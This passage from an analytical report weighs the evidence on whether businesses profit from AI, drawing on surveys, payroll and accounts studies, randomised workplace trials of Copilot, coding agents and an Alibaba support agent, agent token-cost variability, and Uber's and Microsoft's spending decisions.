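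Even 0.6% in one year is more than twice what American executives in the four-country study reported over three years. The surveys took place at nearly the same time, so the difference shows how much such small averages depend on who was surveyed and which answers they could choose.

The average also includes firms that spent nothing on AI. Firms that invested in 2025 had an implied gain of 0.8% to 1.5%, depending on the sector. Gains were most closely associated with aiming to improve products and reach customers, and less with aiming to cut costs. This fits Althoff's wish for AI to bring growth, although firms that were already expanding may have been more likely to pursue those aims.

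Among firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology too immature and 36% said their staff were not trained to use it. Embedded engineers could help with training, but many of these firms are too small for a supplier to want to send any. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, an August column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), still described adoption as "widespread but shallow".

### Danish workers' pay and hours

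Executives' answers are still opinions, even when the sample is good. Denmark allows a stricter test because its statistics office can link a worker's survey answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses these records to study AI chatbots in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. Its latest survey, from late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and the pay records run to December 2024. The paper updates an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

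Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the chatbots did not cause this gap. Pay records show that the first group already earned more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay changed after the release, a method called difference-in-differences, and found that the gap did not grow.

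The average effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2%. The researchers also found no detectable effect on earnings among daily chatbot users or among workers who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbots were about what would otherwise be expected, and their wage bills did not change noticeably.

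The workers mostly agreed with the records. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average effect users reported was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on their occupation and employer, which is roughly a tenth of the time savings they reported.

Users put most of the time they saved into more work. 85% said they had moved time to other tasks, about 30% had spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework. About 35% of new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

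These results rule out the possibility that companies used chatbots to turn the saving into substantially lower wage bills, since such cuts would appear in the payroll records. Companies could still have gained from more or better output, and when staff produce more for the same pay, the employer keeps the whole benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test for such gains because their data on company finances ended in 2022.

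The study also suggests that support from employers makes a large difference to chatbot use, which is relevant to the claim that organisations need help with AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used them and 28% did so daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but even this full package had no detectable effect on pay or staffing. The package is a much smaller change than having engineers redesign a process around agents, so the result does not show that Microsoft's approach will fail.

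The European Central Bank's June 2026 survey of consumers covers newer tools. Among euro-area workers who used AI, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said it improved quality, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Those who did not produce more most often said the reason was the extra time they needed for review. These are workers' own estimates, without the payroll records that make the Danish study useful.

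### Company accounts and the 4% gain

Company accounts, unlike payroll records, can show whether firms with AI sell more per employee. In the most encouraging study, done for the Bank for International Settlements, researchers matched answers from the European Investment Bank's investment survey to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. They estimated that adopting AI raised revenue per employee by about 4% at more than 12,000 European and American firms, with no sign of short-term job losses, according to the economics consultancy Cebr (2026). *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, notes that the gains were concentrated in large firms.

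This 4% gain is about 14 times the 0.29% that executives reported. One reason is that the 4% applies to firms that adopted AI, while the 0.29% averages over all firms. But 69% of the firms in the executive panels used AI, so even if they made the entire gain, their average would be only about 0.4%. Earlier adopters probably also had a specific purpose for AI, whereas a firm can now count as an adopter by buying a single subscription. Executives may also fail to notice a gain that builds up over several years, or the researchers may have credited AI with some of the effect of other investments.

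The 4% is also a gain before costs, not an ROI. The study attributes it to capital deepening, meaning that each employee works with more equipment or software, which the firm has to pay for. At a firm with sales of $300,000 per employee, a 4% gain adds $12,000 a year in sales per employee, of which the firm might keep $4,000 before paying for AI. The same gain would give an ROI of about 14% if the AI and related equipment cost $3,500 per employee a year, and −20% if they cost $5,000.

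In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, by contrast, capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the implied productivity gains, because most adopters rent their AI. The two studies may therefore describe different kinds of adopter.

Older European studies, which the review also lists, give mixed results:

- French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 had higher sales and employment. The effects were positive for AI in computer security but slightly negative for AI in administrative processes.
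- Another French study, using data from 2019, found that AI made firms' productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI instead of developing it themselves.
- German firms that used AI in 2018 tended to be more productive, which may simply mean that productive firms adopt new technology earlier.

All three predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how large returns are today. But the finding that AI in administrative processes had slightly negative effects is a reason for caution about automating office work, which is a large part of what suppliers now offer.

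*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2025, finds that large American companies with deeper AI adoption do not consistently have more revenue per employee. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence that the gains may not have arrived yet. It also suggests that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. In that case, a simple comparison could make AI look useless even if it helped every firm that adopted it.

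The effect of AI may depend on how much a firm spends on it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending through Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment, to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting AI, while light spenders saw no significant change. This fits the idea that shallow use achieves little, but firms that expect to grow may both buy more AI and hire more people. Ramp's customers are also not a representative sample, and a larger workforce does not show that the AI was profitable.

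### National productivity

A worthwhile productivity gain at many firms can still be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose AI raises productivity by 4% at firms that produce a fifth of a country's output. National productivity would rise by 0.8%, adding about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth if the firms adopted AI gradually over four years. Recessions, energy prices and data revisions can easily change annual growth by more than that.

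Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026. Their view weighs against Brynjolfsson's suggestion in February that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", though it does not rule out one later. They also note that most firms do not use AI intensively, if at all.

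Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although the effects aren't clear in national data. Executives choose what to emphasise on these calls, and investors currently like to hear about AI. The calls are therefore better evidence of what companies want to be known for than of what they have gained from AI.

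Data centre construction makes national figures harder to interpret. TechInformed reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital projects in 2025, equal to about 1.31% of American GDP. This spending can raise GDP while the data centres are being built, whether or not the companies that later rent the computing power earn anything from it. GDP growth during an AI investment boom is therefore poor evidence that companies profit from using AI.

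### What an average can tell one customer

These studies include firms that abandoned their projects and firms that no supplier would choose for a case study, so they are a good starting point for a company's expectations. If a supplier promises savings of 20%, the customer has good reason to ask why its project should do so much better than the typical firm's.

But the average does not limit what a well-run project can earn. Suppose a hospital group pays an outside company $2 million a year for medical coding, then spends $400,000 on an AI system that cuts the bill to $1 million. The first-year ROI is 150%, but the group's revenue per employee and payroll don't change. Its finance chief could truthfully tell the Bank of England's panel or its American counterpart that AI had not affected sales per employee.

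The Danish pay records end in December 2024 and cover chatbots rather than agents. The accounts behind the 4% estimate also end in 2024, and the executives in the four-country study responded no later than January 2026. These results therefore can't rule out larger gains from the agents that companies are installing at the end of 2026. But the Danish workers spent the time they saved on other tasks because of how employers organised work, and a more capable model does not change that by itself.

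None of these studies isolates the effect of embedded engineers. Microsoft Frontier Company opened in July 2026, so annual accounts covering a full year of its work with customers cannot appear before the second half of 2027.

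## What controlled trials at work measured

Company records can show that firms with AI sell more per employee, but they rarely show that AI is the reason. Like the better-paid chatbot users in the Danish payroll study, those firms may have been ahead before they had AI.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. If an office offers an AI assistant to whoever wants it, the volunteers may be quicker, keener or less busy than everyone else. Choosing who gets the assistant at random is likely to put similar numbers of such people in the groups with and without it, so any later difference too large to be chance is the effect of the assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such experiments, relies on them for this reason.

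In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a tool to different teams at different times, and researchers compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because managers may start with the teams most likely to succeed.

### An AI agent at Alibaba

Most workplace trials have tested assistants that help a person with a task. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an agent that did the task itself. The Chinese company Alibaba developed the agent in May 2024 using a large language model. That August, it randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the agent, which handled standard requests from start to finish, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves.

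Chats became 3.2% shorter on average, or about 15 seconds on a typical chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. The saving was small partly because the agent was allowed to handle fewer than 10% of chats. Those became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers also had more attention for the remaining chats, which became 1.8% shorter and earned slightly higher ratings.

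The table shows what happened to the 11,069 chats that the agent started, compared with similar chats that people handled alone.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 points |
| Monitoring software passed a technical problem to the worker | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 points |
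| Monitoring software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 points |

These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result, because the trial randomized which workers had the agent but not which chats went wrong. They still show how a supplier could exaggerate a saving without giving a false number. The agent cut the time by almost two-thirds in the chats it finished alone, but the saving across all the work was 3.2%.

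An agent built in late 2026 would probably finish more chats alone. Better problem-solving might not restore the ratings, though, because they fell even when the agent needed no help and customers did not return more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. They also found that ratings fell less when workers took over early than when they waited for the software to detect frustration. Deciding when a worker should step in is part of process design, which Althoff says his engineers will work on.

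Two other registered trials come closer to what Microsoft Frontier Company sells. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and standard Microsoft 365 Copilot at a large company. The company planned to run the experiment in February 2026 with about 2,000 employees and to judge the quality of their work on set tasks. If the agents built with local knowledge did no better than standard Copilot, Althoff's argument for industry expertise would be much weaker. In *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), employees of a large consulting firm train their own agents in a trial that runs until July 2027. Neither registration gives results.

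### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave licences to about half of the workers, chosen at random, and kept the groups unchanged for six months. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and the fourth at Harvard Business School. They tested Copilot in its first year on sale, when it could summarise and draft but did not work as an agent.

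Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in email, meetings and documents, so the results do not depend on anyone's memory. The table gives the average before the trial and the change Copilot caused.

| Measure | Before | Change for everyone given a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, hours a week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
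| Email conversations answered, per week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed, per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from start to completion of a document with co-authors, hours | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Regular users were those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They chose to use it that often, so comparing them directly with everyone else would bring back the problem that random assignment was meant to solve. The researchers instead assumed that the whole difference between the two randomly assigned groups came from people who became regular users because they got a licence. These people made up roughly 36% of the group with licences, and 1.29 hours divided by 0.36 is about 3.6 hours. If occasional users also saved some time, the true figure for regular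 users is lower. A company deciding whether to buy should use the 1.3-hour figure, because it has to pay for every licence.

People answered as many emails as before in less time, but their meetings didn't get shorter and they didn't finish more documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. An employee can change how she reads email without asking anyone, but she can't shorten a weekly meeting unless everyone who attends agrees. Typically, only about 12% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), offers another explanation, which is that people may move more work into meetings if Copilot makes them more useful.

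This pattern fits Althoff's claim that companies must redesign work to profit from AI, but it does not confirm it, because the firms did not redesign work in some departments and leave it unchanged in others.

A worker's employer predicted Copilot use better than industry or earlier work habits did. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest.

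Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The company then cut the target to 100, branch by branch. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, so higher usage figures don't necessarily mean greater benefit.

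More recent records from Microsoft's office software look more favourable. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their activity in programs such as Word by 21.2%, and in communication programs by 7.1%. But these people chose how much to use the AI, and they may have used it more because they had more to write. Activity in Word is also a poor measure of output, since a badly drafted report can take more actions than a good one.

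### Two British evaluations of Copilot

In late 2024, the British government tried Copilot on a large scale. Two official evaluations covered the same three months and the version then on sale, but left opposite impressions.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees from 30 September to 31 December. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* equated to two working weeks a year. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

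The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and published its own evaluation. It also found that Copilot saved time on most tasks, especially writing. But the department "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity" (quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, 2025).

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The 26 minutes is an estimate of time saved, while the Department for Business and Trade also studied what the saved time led to. It combined usage data with diaries, interviews and exercises in which evaluators watched people work, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. It could therefore find problems that can be missed when people are asked only about time saved. Staff made slides more than seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed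 correcting, as Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports. The department found that scheduling and making images took longer, sometimes because Copilot's work was poor and sometimes because people took on tasks they would not have done without it. Colleagues without licences had not noticed licence holders becoming more productive.

Neither evaluation can establish what would have happened without Copilot. The department gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The random choice made the users more typical of the department, but the evaluation did not compare them with a randomly chosen group without licences. Only about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data. A study of this kind could easily miss a modest gain, so the lack of evidence does not mean Copilot had no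 effect.

The reported minutes are plausible. In the trial at 66 companies, each licence saved about 15 minutes a day on email alone, and a third British evaluation found a figure between the two. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day in a six-month trial that ended in March 2025. It is less clear what a department gains from the time saved.

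### Software developers

The newest evidence on agents comes from two studies of programmers, neither of which assigned the tools at random. Both count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A change is merged when it becomes part of the program, usually after a colleague reviews it.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. The study used the output of engineers who had tried neither agent to predict what early adopters would have produced without one. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. These engineers already had an older AI assistant, so 24% is the gain from adding an agent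 to it.

The adopters chose to adopt, possibly just as their projects became busier. To check for such a difference, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect. This makes the result more credible, but it can't exclude a change in the adopters' work that began in January. The researchers disclose that they are Microsoft employees and that Microsoft owns GitHub.

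*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found a larger gain and followed its effects further through the organisation. It tracked 802 developers at a medium-sized software company who used the AI code editor Cursor and then Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, to about one and a half times its earlier level in the researchers' stricter estimate.

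With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated checks soon covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, so no fall in quality was visible by April 2026. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely present in older ones, which is discouraging for a bank or manufacturer that runs on old systems. He and colleagues regard the company as close to ideal for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend, and consider its results an upper bound.

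Randomised trials with programmers mostly tested older tools. The best-known figure, a 55% increase in speed with GitHub Copilot, comes from a trial in which GitHub's own researchers gave 95 developers a single exercise that took about two hours, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined data on 4,867 developers from field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. It estimated that an assistant that suggests the next lines of code raised output by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

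By contrast, a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a range of 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected to be faster. The result is now out of date because it concerns early-2025 tools, such as Cursor, from before agents became common in programming.

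METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many of the developers used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out zero effect.

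METR considers even these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed people and tasks that stood to gain the most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data, starting from an overall speedup of 6% and reaching 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

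The follow-up means the 19% slowdown is not sound evidence about current tools. It also shows that trials get harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Surveys are a poor substitute for trials. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents typically believed AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

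### Customer support and inexperienced staff

The best-known study of a staggered rollout is "Generative AI at Work", published in 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI tool suggested replies to more than 5,000 customer support agents at a business software company, and the agents could use or ignore them, according to Quartz. The tool used a language model from before the release of ChatGPT.

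Agents with the tool resolved about 14 to 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices 34% more, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Experienced agents gained very little, and the quality of their work fell slightly. AI Native Landscape reports that agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool, and that fewer workers left.

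This is one of the most promising results in the literature for employers, because a company gets more from the wages it pays during training if new staff become fully productive sooner, and spends less on recruitment if fewer people leave. A call centre that replaces much of its staff every year would benefit far more than an office where most staff have a decade of experience in the job. The average gain at one workplace is therefore a poor forecast for another with a different mix of experience.

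The people who gain most from code suggestions may not gain most from agents. Field trials of code suggestions found the largest gains among less experienced developers. But in Microsoft's 2026 rollout of agents, both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than those in between, and some engineers told the researchers that judging an agent's output takes experience.

### From minutes saved to profit

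The email time saving at the 66 companies is a useful example because random assignment makes it credible that Copilot caused it. At 1.29 hours per licence per week, a company with 1,000 licences would save about 56,800 hours over 44 working weeks. Several things have to happen before any of those hours become profit.

Time saved in one program overstates the net saving if people spend some of it checking summaries, correcting drafts or doing tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The Department for Business and Trade observed all three. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the time an engineer would have needed to write AI-assisted code by hand is an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineer would have written less.

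Copilot gave people longer stretches without email, which are more useful than scattered minutes, but they did not complete more documents. They may have done better work or other work that the software could not measure, or they may have kept the time for themselves. Anders Humlum, who ran the Danish study, told Fortune that workers have "limited space" to tell a manager they could take on more when their employer does not openly encourage AI.

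A bottleneck later in the process can cancel the gain. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, much of the new code would have waited for review if reviewers had kept reading every change as carefully as before.

**Quality.** *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) randomly assigned 128 employees of an industrial company to do three tasks with or without generative AI. AI made them faster at all three. It improved quality when they had to present knowledge or create something new, but lowered it when they had to find information. An error in a report can cost a company more than the time saved writing it.

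Even a real gain in speed may not save money. At Alibaba, workers were paid per chat, and for chats the agent could handle, they received the same amount whether or not the agent handled them. Shorter chats therefore did not reduce the labour cost per chat. To save money, Alibaba would have had to change the rates, and workers would have had reason to object.

The next table puts numbers on some of these steps. Only the starting figure comes from the trial. The shares are invented.

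| Step | Share kept | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Email time saved by 1,000 licences in a year | | 56,800 |
| After checking and correcting the AI's work | 80% | 45,400 |
| Spent on useful extra work | 50% | 22,700 |
| Output that the next person can use | 60% | 13,600 |

No single loss looks large, but the shares multiply, so only 24% of the hours remain. If the company can turn every remaining hour into money at $50 an hour, it gains about $680,000. That would not cover the $760,000 the hypothetical company in the first section spent in its first year.

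The multiplication also shows that help would be most valuable in turning free time into useful work. Raising the share of free time used this way from 50% to 75% would increase the final benefit by half, to just over $1 million, without any improvement in the AI. A manager can raise that share by moving work to the people with free time, and an engineer can raise it by redesigning the process with that manager. Only making the assistant better at email would not raise it.

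### Trials that assign whole companies

A trial that divides workers inside one company can't measure the AI's effect on that company's profit, because both groups share the same prices, customers and managers, and the company has only one profit figure. If the company reorganises everyone's work around AI, the comparison also misses the effect of the reorganisation. The trials seldom count what the company paid, and they are short, at 17 days for Alibaba and six months for Copilot, while the J-curve predicts that the largest returns come years later.

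A company can measure AI's financial effects more directly by randomly assigning customers to groups. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer that tested seven uses of AI this way. In one 2023 experiment with nearly 4.8 million shoppers, some saw product descriptions with AI-written text added and others did not, while prices stayed the same. The retailer could then attribute any difference in purchases to the AI. This method works well for a shop because each customer's spending is easy to record, but an accounts department has no equivalent measure.

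A trial can also assign whole companies. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small businesses in Kenya an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and measured the effect on revenue and profit. They could not rule out that the average effect was zero.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, is much more favourable to Althoff. Researchers randomly divided 515 fast-growing startups into two groups and told one how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. Its firms were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group. They did not want more staff, and their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower.

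This is the strongest evidence for Althoff's view that knowing where to use AI matters more than having it. But the largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained much less than the average suggests. A startup can also change its product in a week, unlike a bank with thousands of employees and a regulator. Most importantly, the firms received information, not engineers. If examples of what others have done can produce such gains, a customer might get much of the benefit from a few workshops, at a small fraction of the price of an embedded team. The case for engineers depends on how much more they would add, which the trial did not test.

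Microsoft could test whether sending engineers to customers improves their costs and revenue. Its 6,000 people can't serve every customer at once, so some will have to wait. Among customers that are equally ready, Microsoft could choose at random who gets engineers first, give the others the same software and written advice in the meantime, and compare the two groups after a year or two. A few dozen customers would probably not be enough, because companies differ so much in size and growth. Microsoft would also need to agree on the measures with all of them before the first engineer arrived.

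## What AI bills and usage records show

The workplace trials seldom included what companies paid for the AI. Under usage-based pricing, two employees can ask an agent for the same work and run up very different bills. Several companies overspent in 2026, a problem Althoff's cost guidance is meant to solve.

### Why an agent's bill is hard to predict

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Microsoft explains in a post on agent costs that the software therefore has to send the full context every time, including the instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions and any documents. An agent makes at least one request at each step, and most steps add something to the context, such as a file or an error message.

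If the context starts at S tokens and each step adds another A tokens, an agent that takes n steps sends:

total input = n × S + A × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If an agent's context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, the agent sends a total of 850,000 input tokens over 25 steps and 2.95 million over 50, about 3.5 times as many.

Suppliers reduce this cost through caching, which means storing the model's work on text it has already processed and charging less when the same text is sent again. Caldwell and U (2026) report in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* that cached tokens can be up to 10 times cheaper. At that discount, the 50-step agent's input would cost as much as about 392,000 full-price tokens, and 72% of the charge would still be for repeated text. By default, the cache for OpenAI's models expires after about 5 to 10 minutes without activity, so a developer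 who comes back from a meeting may pay full price for the whole history. GitHub Copilot now keeps the cache for up to 24 hours with some models.

Nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take. It may find a fault in the first file it opens or try five repairs that don't work, and the customer pays for the failed attempts too.

### How much the cost varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models on 500 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. Each model attempted each task four times. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. When the same model repeated the same task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

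Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as runs got longer. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

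A manager can't reliably estimate the bill from how hard the work looks. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Asking the agent to predict its own token use didn't help much either. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

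These models date from 2025. A newer study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks from the same test, varying how the task was described and how much the model reasoned before acting. The average cost of a run rose from about 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting to 56 cents at the highest. Cutting a full description down to a short account of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. Most parts of the description made little difference on their own, but the agent took 7% more turns without concrete examples of what the finished program had to do.

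This gives some support to sending people who understand a customer's work, since they can write such examples. But the savings are only large enough to cover their cost if the customer already spends a lot on agents. If every task description at a company is vague and better ones would remove the whole 29.7% increase, the company would save about 23% of its spending. It would have to spend about $1.1 million a year on agents to cover an engineer who costs $250,000 a year.

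Smékal also found that after one 11-cent trial run on a new task, a simple formula predicted the cost of other settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of cases.

Differences between identical runs matter less to a large company because they average out over many tasks. In Smékal's tests, repeated runs typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 either way. Over 1,000 similar tasks, variation of that size would change the total bill by about 1%. When a company spends several times its budget, the more likely reasons are that more people are using agents, that they are assigning bigger tasks, or that they have switched to more expensive models.

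### Uber's budget and Microsoft's licences

The best-known case is Uber, whose chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April that the company had used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months (*Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, Angelo, 2026). Uber had encouraged heavy use with leaderboards that ranked teams by how much they used the tools.

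Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, finds the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The overrun shows that the forecast was wrong, but the tools may still have been worth the money. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said in May that the link between the company's use of Claude Code and useful new features for consumers was very hard to draw and "not there yet."

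Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes. If an engineer costs the company $100 an hour and spends the full amount on one tool, the tool has to produce 15 extra hours' worth of work a month, or about 9% of a 160-hour month, to break even. Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more pull requests after adopting coding agents, according to the study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues. A similar gain at Uber could cover the cost if the extra code was worth having.

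By August, Naga was more positive. He wrote that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while costs went down. Uber had improved its caching, changed the default model and shown engineers their hourly spending. But Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, describes this as a fall in the cost per token and notes that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If four times as many people each use the same number of tokens at half the price, the bill doubles. Neither the number of users nor the cost per token gives the cost of a finished feature, which Macdonald was looking for.

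In May, The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its internal Claude Code licences and moving developers to GitHub Copilot CLI, about six months after it had opened Claude Code to thousands of employees. According to The Decoder, the official reason was to standardise on one tool, but The Verge's sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major reason. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with the developers.

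It is unclear how much Microsoft expected to save. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the change replaced a payment to Anthropic with the cost of running its own tool, and Microsoft did not ask developers to use less AI. The decision still shows that a buyer may be unwilling to pay for a tool that is popular and may well raise output.

The headline of Angelo's article goes further, claiming that AI costs more than human employees. This claim is based on a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, that his team spends far more on computing than on staff. Catanzaro runs applied deep learning research, which uses an unusual amount of computing, so his team is a poor guide to costs at a bank or a retailer.

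### What cost specialists said at FinOps X

FinOps X, held in San Diego in June 2026, is a conference for people who manage technology spending. Forrester's *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* (2026) reports 2,500 attendees, up 25% from the previous year. The research firm had called AI costs a "nascent but growing" theme in 2025, but they dominated the 2026 event.

Uptime Institute's *A culture of token abundance collides with financial reality* (2026) reports that conference attendees said their companies were using AI in real applications but found both its cost and its value hard to quantify. The attendees were specialists whose job is to know the cost, so companies without such staff probably know even less. Cost problems were a natural topic at this conference, so the attendees' accounts don't show how common overruns are.

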